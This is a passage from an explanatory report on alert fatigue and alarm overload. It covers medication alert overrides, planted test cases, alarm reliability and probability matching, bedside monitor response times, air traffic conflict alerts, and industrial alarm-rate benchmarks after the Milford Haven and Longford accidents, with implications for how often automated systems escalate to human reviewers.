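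The students leaned towards overriding. Their odds of a correct response were 4.5 times as high when the right answer was to override as when it was to cancel the order. This tendency would not show up in a log of response times, or in an accuracy score from a ward where nearly every alert should be overridden.

A hospital that wants to use dwell time has to set its own cut-off, because typical times differ between hospitals. Baysari and colleagues cite an American children's hospital where the median was eight seconds, more than three times the median for inpatient alerts at Duke. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* suggests using eye trackers to find out whether doctors pay attention to an alert. Eye trackers could identify alerts that nobody looked at, although a doctor can look at an alert without thinking about it.

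### Stated reasons

Many systems ask doctors why they are overriding an alert. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the answers from ten American healthcare organisations, where clinicians overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts. The lists of reasons ranged from three to 100 options, some of which had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". Clinicians gave a reason for about two million overrides, and chose an unrelated one for 84,911 of these (4%).

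These irrelevant answers are good evidence that some clinicians picked a reason without reading it. The real share of careless answers is probably above 4%, because people who pick at random or always take the top item will often choose a reason that sounds sensible. Earlier studies found that doctors who have to type a reason often enter a space or random characters. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024) starts to classify override reasons for AHRQ and could lead to better lists. But a shorter list of sensible reasons would also make careless answers harder to spot.

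Some reasons for overriding an alert are promises, and reviewers can check whether the doctor kept them. "Will monitor" is often the most common reason, and it accounted for a third of the 6,551 overrides in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers checked 121 appropriate overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, and found that the doctor had ordered the right test in time in only 43 (36%). Doctors who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases.

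A doctor who promised to order a test but didn't may have forgotten to order it rather than ignored the alert. An override with no explanation may also have had a reason behind it. In the same study, doctors chose "other" for 80 overrides and explained nothing, but reviewers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had already taken both drugs together.

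Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, studied alerts that intensive care staff overrode by choosing the reason "inaccurate warning". Staff chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%), and only 22 of the 493 clinicians ever used it. The clinician who used it most chose it for 39% of their overrides. Rehr and colleagues conclude that these clinicians chose it deliberately. Reviewers judged 66% of the 93 overrides they examined to be appropriate, but none of the overrides of interaction alerts.

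A deliberate answer can still be wrong. The interaction alerts were accurate, and the clinicians may have meant that the danger was small because intensive care patients are already under close watch. We also learn little from the study about the other 99% of overrides. Many of those alerts were probably useless too, but clinicians had no reason to say so. Clinicians also rarely corrected the underlying problem. Only one of the 48 allergy records behind these alerts changed during the patient's stay in intensive care.

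### Planted test cases

Researchers can also mix cases with known answers into a person's work and see which ones the person catches. *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts* (van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues, 2010) reports a test of this kind with 18 junior doctors in Rotterdam, who thought they were testing how easy the prescribing software was to use. They entered orders for six invented patients in a noisy room while a pager went off. The researchers had designed the orders to trigger 13 alerts, seven of which the doctors should have overridden. Afterward, they asked each doctor why they had responded as they did.

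The doctors handled 30% of the alerts wrongly. Unlike logs and charts, the interviews could distinguish reflexive mistakes from considered ones. In her thesis, van der Sijs attributes only 8 of the 63 errors to acting without conscious attention. Three of these happened when a window showed two alerts in succession and doctors clicked past the second without noticing it. In the other 55, the doctors had reasoned about the alert but got it wrong.

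The doctors did worst on an alert warning that captopril, a blood pressure drug, can cause a dangerous drop in pressure in someone who already takes a diuretic. Doctors can usually ignore this alert, because it matters only when a patient is starting captopril. This patient was starting it and needed a lower dose, but 15 of the 18 doctors handled the alert wrongly. They had applied a rule that usually works to a case where it did not, and several said they could monitor the patient's blood pressure.

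The figure of 8 in 63 probably understates reflexive dismissal. When the researchers were unsure how much thought a doctor had given a response, they assumed more rather than less. Doctors may also have made up reasons afterwards for clicks they had barely thought about, and people tend to concentrate more in a test than at the end of a shift. The test also provides little evidence of how doctors respond to an alert about the most dangerous order, a thousandfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin. All 18 doctors handled the order correctly, but 15 had noticed the mistake themselves and never saw the alert.

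Airports plant test cases in live work. Software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the security officer spots them. In the European Union, officers who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one airport caught 88% of the planted images.

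The officers may catch fewer than 88% of real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. After correcting for the extra missed images in their sample, they found that 34% looked artificial in some way or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images where the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% where it had added the weapon to a bag. An officer who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without looking carefully for real weapons. Officers also know that tests are coming, and the tests make threats more common and give officers regular feedback, both of which may improve detection.

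A catch rate also has to be read alongside a count of false alarms. An officer who stopped every bag would catch every planted gun, and a reviewer who refused every request from an automated system would pass a test made up only of dangerous requests. The test therefore has to include safe requests that look suspicious.

Testing one person this way is slow. If a reviewer sees 50 requests a day and one in 100 is a planted danger, it takes 40 working days to collect 20 of them. If the reviewer catches 18, the estimated catch rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Planting more cases gives a faster answer but makes the work less like the real job.

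Hospitals have a further difficulty, because a planted order in a real patient's record could reach the patient. Van der Sijs and colleagues therefore used the software's test mode, which meant taking the doctors off the ward. An AI agent's approval prompts are easier to test, since the software can show a harmful command and block it even if the person approves it. The result may still apply only to the kind of request tested. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that little is known about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully also look closely at the actions it asks to take.

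## What makes people stop responding: false alarms, repetition or sheer number?

Researchers have blamed alert fatigue on false alarms, on repeats of the same alert and on the sheer number of alerts. Each explanation implies a different limit on how often a system can escalate. If false alarms are the main cause, a system could escalate often, provided that most of its escalations were justified. If repetition is the main cause, the system could refer many different cases but should avoid asking the same question twice. If sheer number is the main cause, people would eventually stop reading even well-chosen cases.

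Hospital records rarely separate the effects of false alarms, repetition and sheer number, because all three tend to rise together. When software has a lower threshold for raising alerts, it produces more of them, a larger share are false, and many of the extra ones tell doctors something they already know.

### Why most warnings about rare events are false

Suppose 1% of the cases a detector examines are dangerous. It flags 95% of the dangerous cases (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe cases. Only 95 of its 1,085 warnings are true, so its positive predictive value is about 9%.

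The general formula, with *p* for the share of cases that are dangerous, is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, nearly every case is safe, so the predictive value depends mostly on how often the detector flags safe cases. Raising the sensitivity to 100% lifts the predictive value only from 8.8% to 9.2%, while raising the specificity to 99% lifts it to 49%. If dangerous cases become ten times rarer, the original detector's predictive value drops below 1%.

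Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that low predictive values are common even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Operators of such a detector may not realise how good it is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek assume in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014) that operators learn from experience roughly how often an alarm is true, but do not learn the detector's sensitivity or specificity. A good detector of rare events and a bad detector of common ones can therefore look the same to an operator.

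Designers often accept more false alarms on purpose. Colcombe (2006) explains in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations* that aviation designers set the alarm threshold low because failing to warn of a collision is far worse than raising a false alarm. They also need to warn the pilot early enough to turn away. A warning a moment before impact would almost always be right, but it would come too late to act on. The further ahead the software predicts, the more often wind or a planned turn will make the prediction wrong.

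### When an alarm is worth answering

Answering an alarm costs time and attention whether or not the alarm is true. Call that cost *C*. Let *L* be the loss that a response avoids when the problem is real, and *q* the chance that it is real. Ignoring the alarm then costs *q* × *L* on average, so a person should respond when:

*q* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to check a flagged request, and a bad request that gets past her takes an hour to put right. *C*/*L* is then 2/60, or about 3%, so she should check every request flagged by the detector that is right 9% of the time. If a bad request took only ten minutes to put right, the ratio would be 20%, and she should ignore that detector. If a bad request takes an hour to put right but she spots only half of the bad ones she checks, the loss avoided falls by half and the threshold doubles to about 7%.

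A fully attentive person can therefore sensibly decide to ignore every alarm. When all the alarms look alike, they have the same *q*, so under the rule a person should answer either all of them or none.

Workload also affects whether an alarm is worth answering. Spending two minutes on one matters little on a quiet afternoon but a great deal when six other requests are waiting, so a person might rightly answer an alarm one day and ignore the same alarm on another. On a hospital ward, the nurse spends the time but the patient is harmed if a real alarm is ignored, so what is reasonable for the nurse may be bad for the patient.

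### Matching the response rate to the alarms' reliability

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task that required quick hand movements, and interrupted it with alarms based on those in airliner cockpits. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none.

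The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an insistent one. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss's (1993) dissertation on the same students, reports that alarm urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

Matching makes people miss true alarms if they look like false ones. Someone who answers 25% of the alarms at random will miss 75% of the true ones. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of reliability, including that of the 9% detector.

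| Share of alarms that are true | True alarms per 100 | True alarms answered by matching | True alarms missed | Share of true alarms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 91% |
| 25% | 25 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 75% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 75% | 75 | 56.25 | 18.75 | 25% |

Some people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, choosing at random which ones to answer. They do worse than someone who picks the better of answering every alarm and ignoring every alarm, unless those two are equally good, because matching mixes the two and its total loss falls between theirs. Suppose a response counts as a loss of 1, a missed danger counts as a loss of 20, and 25% of alarms are true. For every 100 alarms, the loss is 100 for answering all of them, 500 for ignoring all of them and 400 for matching (25 from responses and 375 from missed dangers). If a missed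 danger counts as a loss of only 2, the loss is 100 for answering all, 50 for ignoring all and 62.5 for matching.

Matching, or responding to warnings only as often as they are true, can also undo the benefit of a sensitive detector. The detector whose warnings are true 9% of the time flags 95 of every 100 dangers, but a person who matches by choosing warnings at random acts on only about eight of them. A stricter detector might flag 80 of the 100, with a specificity of 99.5%. About 62% of its warnings would be true, so the same person would act on about 49 dangers.

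People match, choosing each option about as often as it proves right, even in settings that have nothing to do with fatigue. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports experiments in which people made choices for money and matched even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Many of those who matched agreed that always choosing the likelier option was better once somebody described that strategy to them. People who matched also scored lower on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. These results suggest that some low response rates reflect an intuitive way of choosing, and that explaining the better strategy might help more than giving people a rest.

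People can respond at a rate that matches the alarms' reliability without choosing at random. The Seoul doctors heeded 7% of alerts when 7% were relevant, but they caught 13 of the 28 relevant alerts, and choosing at random would have caught only about two. Real alerts differ from one another and doctors know their patients, so the losses in the table are close to a worst case.

### Slow responses and the chance to check

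People may also answer an unreliable alarm late. Getty and colleagues had participants track a target and rewarded them for tracking accurately and answering warnings quickly. When most warnings were true, participants answered quickly. As the predictive value (the share of warnings that are true) fell to middle-to-low levels, responses split into a quick group and a slow group, and at the lowest values most were slow. Manzey and colleagues put the change between 39%, where most responses were still quick, and 25%, where most were not.

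Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the experiment's rewards and penalties. The participants had worked out that they did better by tracking than by rushing to a warning that was probably false. Their behaviour contrasts with that of the students who matched, perhaps because the payoffs were explicit, or because participants could choose how long to delay a response rather than only whether to make one. In either case, participants changed their behaviour when the warnings became less reliable, which is hard to explain by the number of warnings alone.

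People are also less likely to ignore unreliable alarms when they can check them before acting. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who monitored product quality in a simulated plant while doing other tasks. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When participants had no way to check an alarm and half or fewer were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered. This effect was much smaller when they could look at the underlying data first, even if checking took more effort, though the result depended on how much other work they had.

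That is good news for systems that escalate a decision together with its evidence, because a reviewer who can easily check the evidence doesn't have to guess from past reliability whether an alert is right. But checking still takes time, and the experiments lasted only hours, so they don't show how reviewers would respond over years.

False alarms also don't always make the overall result worse. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. An automated alert was right 75% of the time. In one experiment it made ten false alarms and ten misses per 80 aircraft, and in the other it made 16 false alarms and four misses. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alert, but they kept the cursor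 on target better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses did more harm than false alarms.

Their explanation distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means attending to other work while it is silent. If the alert rarely misses anything, a pilot can safely look away from the traffic display. People can rely on the 9% detector in the same way, because only five of the 8,915 cases it does not flag are dangerous. However, Colcombe's dissertation, which reports four experiments with the same kind of display, found that more false alarms made the pilots' other work worse. The benefit may therefore depend on the task, such as how hard it is to return to the joystick after an interruption.

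### Repeats and sheer number in primary care

Laboratory experiments can vary alarm reliability while keeping everything else the same, but they are too short to show what happens over years. Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at their network of New York clinics to distinguish two kinds of alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, people receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. In desensitisation, they respond less to a particular alert the more often they have seen it.

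If overload is the main problem, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. If desensitisation is the main problem, clinicians should accept a new alert often at first and less often as the months pass. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due a vaccine, and 326,203 drug alerts. Clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders and 1,000 drug alerts a year.

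Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for those who received fewer. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any one of them (margin of error 18% to 40%). Repetition was also associated with lower acceptance, which fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

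If receiving more reminders causes clinicians to accept a smaller share of them, then beyond some point adding reminders reduces the total accepted. Compared with one reminder per visit, clinicians would accept 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as many at two, 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 times as many at three, 1.37 times at four and 1.20 times at five. The total would peak at about three reminders per visit, close to the number these clinicians received, although the margin of error allows a peak anywhere from two to five.

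The link may not be causal, though. A clinician who ignores a reminder about a vaccine will probably see it again at the patient's next visit. Ignoring reminders would then raise both the number per visit and the share of repeats, producing the same pattern even if neither affected the clinician's attention. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' average rates, so they cannot rule this out. Patients with more illnesses also trigger more reminders and leave clinicians less time for each.

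Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians accepted reminders at nearly twice the rate for each additional drug alert they received per visit. This fits poorly with the idea that every extra interruption uses up attention, but they suspect that an unmeasured factor explains it, such as patients who take many drugs.

Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues, and any difference was too small to detect. This is weaker evidence about workload than it seems, because a yearly total mainly reflects how many days a clinician works. It is little help in judging whether a doctor who is running late reads her alerts, and the records had no information about time pressure or interruptions. Timing could matter as well, since the reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. One of the Australian doctors interviewed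 by Newton and colleagues described dismissing alerts at that moment because "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal".

The results for drug alerts pointed in the same direction, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. About a third of the alerts were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of later repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first one.

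As with the catheter alert in Singapore, many of these clinicians may have been repeating a decision they had already made. But with an override rate of 99.9%, the repeated alert offers almost no protection if the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail. A system that escalates the same question again would have to show the reviewer what has changed.

There is little evidence that the sheer number of alerts leads to worse decisions rather than just more overrides. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of interaction alerts for warfarin in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. They also cite a randomised trial of public health messages, sent by email, fax or text, in which each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. However, an influential review of override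 studies found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Comparing hospitals this way is a crude test, since a hospital with many alerts may also have better ones.

### Whether people tire of a particular alert

Ancker and colleagues found no general decline in responses to new alerts. They had enough data to follow six new reminders, seen by 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for people over 65. By late in the season, many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

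Six reminders are too few to settle the question. The clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year, so they may have grown used to alerts in general before these six arrived.

A longer study of a single alert did find a decline. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed 178 doctors for 36 weeks as software alerted them to patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's *Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, the response rate started at about 50%, fell by 2.7% every two weeks, then levelled off and was still 35% at the end. Ancker and colleagues describe the fall as 2.7% a week, but that would have left the rate at about 19%.

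Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. The doctors may have lost interest, as desensitisation predicts. They may also have run out of suitable patients, because eligible, willing patients would tend to join early and the alert would keep returning for the rest. In that case the alert's predictive value fell over the 36 weeks, and the doctors were right to refer fewer people. The decline was steeper among community doctors than among university doctors, who perhaps felt more involved in the research.

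The faster dismissals of the catheter alert are just as hard to interpret, because the doctors had also learned what it said. To isolate desensitisation, researchers would have to keep an alert equally useful for months and measure whether people missed a growing share of the cases that mattered. Neither the reminders nor the trial alerts were tested this way.

### Nurses and bedside monitors

Bedside monitors sound far more often than prescribing software, so they are a harsher test. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed the rooms of 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, with up to six cameras in each. They recorded 36 nurses over 210 hours. Half the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward.

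A physician reviewed the footage and judged each alarm actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition were actionable, compared with 1.0% on the ward.

The researchers then timed how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in through a door or window. They counted only potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the times in minutes, from their statistical model and from the raw data.

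| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, model | Intensive care, observed median | Ward, model | Ward, observed median | Ward, time until nurses had answered 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In the model, responses took two to three times as long after the heaviest exposure as after the lightest. The raw data for the ward show a less consistent pattern. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, faster than after a quiet spell, but a quarter went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. This split resembles the quick and slow groups in Getty and colleagues' experiment. Nurses may have decided that some alarms needed a prompt response and others could wait.

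Nurses had little information when deciding whether to respond. Most alarms sent a text to the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor", so a wriggling baby and a failing heart produced the same message.

Bonafide and colleagues say their results are consistent with alarm fatigue, but do not claim to have proved it. The sample was too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were. Eighty alarms in two hours is one every 90 seconds, and a nurse with three other patients cannot answer at that rate, however alert she feels. She may also know the child is fine because she has just left the room. Only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward were in the heaviest category. An earlier study they cite, of adults after orthopaedic surgery, also found slower responses for the patients with the most alarms, but it has the same weakness.

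A larger follow-up at a children's hospital examined some of these other explanations. *These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or one in 235 and one for every 11 hours of film. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the factors that affected response times included how long the nurse had been working, how ill the child was, the number of patients per nurse, and physical and mental fatigue.

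Ordinary tiredness and staffing explain part of the delay, and nurses also consider which child is in danger. Neither study can separate the effect of the number of false alarms from the effect of their share of the total, because when 99% or more of alarms need no action, counting those alarms is practically the same as counting all alarms.

### Why air traffic controllers still respond to true alerts

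Air traffic control is the clearest counterexample. Conflict alerts warn a controller that two aircraft may be about to fly too close together, and many are false. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 495 of these alerts for a "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alerts lead people to neglect true ones or answer them late.

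Overall, 45% of the air traffic conflict alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper by Wickens and colleagues, describes nearly the same data from five facilities. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that these controllers responded more slowly. They concluded that the false alerts had not caused a cry-wolf effect.

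Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They watch the traffic on radar all the time, so they usually know about a conflict already and can see when an alert is false. A nurse in the corridor cannot see the child and has only the alarm to rely on. This fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that people neglect far fewer alarms when they can check them against other data.

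The controllers' alerts were also much more reliable than those in hospitals: 55% were true, compared with 7% of the alerts reviewed in Seoul and 1% of the alarms on the Philadelphia ward. In Getty and colleagues' experiment, people still answered quickly when only 39% of warnings were true. The controllers' good record is therefore about what the laboratory results would predict, and it does not show how they would cope if 99% of alerts were false. High stakes also give controllers a reason to respond. A collision could kill hundreds of people, so *C*/*L* is tiny and even an unreliable alert is worth a glance.

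Other estimates of the share of needless alerts are higher. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were unnecessary in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figure was 91%. They based these estimates on the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses. Low-altitude warnings would be a harder test of the cry-wolf effect, but Wickens and colleagues studied only conflict alerts.

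Their sample may also have been too small to reveal a slight tendency to neglect true alerts, since only about 270 of the alerts were true, or roughly 55 per facility. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace. They suggest that if frequent false conflict alerts share a sound with other warnings, controllers might come to disregard those warnings as well.

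Seeing the traffic for themselves protected controllers less when the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to picture. In these cases, controllers relied more on the alerting system to find the conflict, yet complied less with its alerts. They needed the system's help most here, and were also least able to tell a true alert from a false one.

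## How many alarms can a control-room operator handle?

Even an operator who trusts every alarm can receive more than they have time to read. The clearest cases come from industrial control rooms, where one fault can disrupt a whole plant and set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. After this happened at a Welsh refinery in 1994, British regulators and engineers began to quantify how many alarms one person can handle.

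### Milford Haven and Longford

On 24 July 1994, a lightning strike disrupted the Milford Haven refinery. For several hours afterwards, the operators received more than one alarm every two or three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, whose author used to inspect plants for HSE. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a knock-out vessel, which separates liquid from gas. The vessel overfilled, and the explosion that followed caused about £48 million of damage.

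In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. Even if they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds to recognise, acknowledge and act on each one. Most of the refinery's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, although many only gave information, so the operators could not use priority to find the few that mattered for safety.

The excess of alarms was one of several problems at Milford Haven. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also mentions control screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. HSE recommended that companies make safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish from the rest and limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It also said that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's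 response to an alarm.

Four years later, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers, injured eight and cut off most of the gas supply to the state of Victoria for two weeks. Operators at Longford had been ignoring alarms long before the accident. They received hundreds to thousands of alarms in 12 hours and often ran the plant with alarms active, according to *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004), which used testimony from the Royal Commission that investigated the explosion.

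On the night before the explosion, the level of condensate (liquid that forms as the gas cools) in a vessel called Absorber B rose past its alarm limit. By about six in the morning it was too high for the instrument to measure, and it stayed there well into the next shift without the panel operator attending to it. Very cold condensate spilled over into other equipment. After the pumps that circulated warm oil stopped, a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle, and it broke when warm oil flowed through again.

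That morning the panel operator was also answering phones, helping to test alarms at a pumping station 80 kilometres away and shutting down another piece of equipment. Conlin and O'Meara also found that other people in the control room sometimes acknowledged alarms for him, and he might not learn of one until he next looked over the panel. A record that somebody had acknowledged an alarm therefore did not show that the panel operator knew about it.

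Alarms explain only part of the accident. AIDR's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* reports that the Royal Commission concluded the ultimate cause was a failure to give employees the knowledge they needed. An operator who had looked into the high condensate level might not have realised that it could lead to an explosion. The Commission recommended that companies running such plants make a formal safety case to a regulator.

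### Where the benchmarks come from

Most alarm benchmarks go back to Publication 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, first published in 1999 with support from HSE. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the guide's goal for normal running as less than one alarm every ten minutes. Two in ten minutes is manageable, and five will probably demand too much of the operator. After an upset, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes is manageable, and more than 20 is hard to cope with. ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation published in 2009, uses similar numbers.

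More than ten alarms in ten minutes usually counts as an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines the flood as over when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. The target is to spend less than 1% of the time in a flood, or about seven hours a month.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre also explains the goal of one alarm per ten minutes. It expects an operator to take ten minutes on average to evaluate a problem, correct it and see the reading start to recover. This cannot be the whole basis for the benchmarks, because an operator who needed ten undivided minutes for each alarm could not manage two in that time.

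David Strobhar, an engineer who specialises in operators' work, said in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA had based its numbers largely on consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 had essentially reused them. If so, the agreement between the two documents is not independent evidence that the numbers are right.

These figures come from the first and third editions of EEMUA's guide. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has separate sections on workload in steady running and in abnormal conditions. It also classifies alarm systems as robust, stable, reactive or overloaded.

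The standards set a separate limit on the peak alarm rate because the average doesn't show whether alarms arrive in bursts. An operator who receives 144 alarms in 24 hours averages one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them arrive in the same ten minutes.

A low average does not guarantee that operators will take alarms seriously, either. Human Factors 101 quotes Andrew Hopkins, who wrote a book about Longford and put the usual load there at 300 or 400 alarms a day or more. Over 24 hours, 300 to 400 alarms would be two or three every ten minutes, close to the rate that EEMUA calls manageable. Esso's investigators counted 8,500 in one 12-hour shift, but operators were also used to running the plant with alarms active, usually without serious consequences. That habit, which a count of new alarms does not measure, may have taught them to ignore the level in Absorber B, rather than floods of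 alarms.

### The Louisiana State University experiments

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of oil companies, control-system vendors and academics, funded two studies at Louisiana State University to test the benchmarks. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) recruited 39 participants to run a simulated oil pipeline. Each completed ten scenarios, one for each combination of five alarm rates and two displays. One display listed alarms in the order they arrived, and the other grouped them by priority.

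The student participants responded about as quickly at ten alarms per ten minutes as at one. At 20 they were significantly slower. They answered high-priority alarms sooner by letting low-priority ones wait. Grouping the alarms by priority improved performance at this rate by about 40%, according to Automation World.

Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, recommend no more than one alarm per minute, ten times EEMUA's goal for normal running. This was the highest rate tested at which the students kept up their speed. The researchers did not test any rate between ten and 20 alarms per ten minutes, so the students might have started to slow down anywhere in that range.

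The second study, *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators. Each scenario lasted an hour instead of ten minutes, and the alarm rates were 15, 20, 25 and 30 per ten minutes. About 80% of the alarms had low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, the mix that EEMUA and ISA recommend.

The professional operators took 19 seconds per alarm on average at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Their response times were significantly longer at 30 alarms per ten minutes than at 25, and low-priority alarms began to queue up. They still responded to high- and medium-priority alarms about as quickly as at lower rates, because they spent less time on low-priority ones.

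Experience helped only when the operators were busy. The professionals also repeated part of the student experiment. They performed about as well as the students at ten alarms per ten minutes, but were about twice as fast at 20. A trial run on a quiet day would therefore be a poor way to predict who will cope in an emergency.

The professionals' experiment also had an easier mix of alarms. 5% of their alarms were high priority, so at 30 alarms per ten minutes they had one or two urgent ones. The students' alarms were split equally between three priorities, so even at ten alarms per ten minutes they had three or four urgent ones. This may be one reason why the professionals could handle more alarms in total, and why grouping the alarms by priority did not significantly speed them up.

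In Chemical Processing, Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who supervised the research, call the EEMUA and ISA numbers conservative and think experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. The consortium's member companies have an interest in this conclusion, because they would have to spend money on their plants to meet the benchmarks. But the experiments do support it for people who have nothing else to do.

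### When alarms start to queue

If 30 alarms arrive every ten minutes and each takes 26 seconds to handle, an operator has 780 seconds of work for every 600 seconds available. The operator can finish 23 alarms in that time, leaving seven. After an hour, about 42 alarms would be waiting, and clearing them would take another 18 minutes even if no new ones arrived.

This calculation assumes that the operator works on one alarm at a time and spends 26 seconds on each. If the 26 seconds includes time that an alarm spent waiting, the work itself took less. Operators can't have given every alarm 26 seconds of undivided attention during the hour-long test, because 180 alarms would have taken 78 minutes. They must have rushed some alarms, left some unfinished or handled several together.

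Delays begin well before the operator runs out of time. If alarms arrive at random, some will come close together and have to wait, even when the operator has spare time overall. Let *s* be the time each alarm takes and *u* the share of the operator's time that alarms take up. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on an alarm:

Average wait = (*u* × *s*) / (2 × (1 − *u*))

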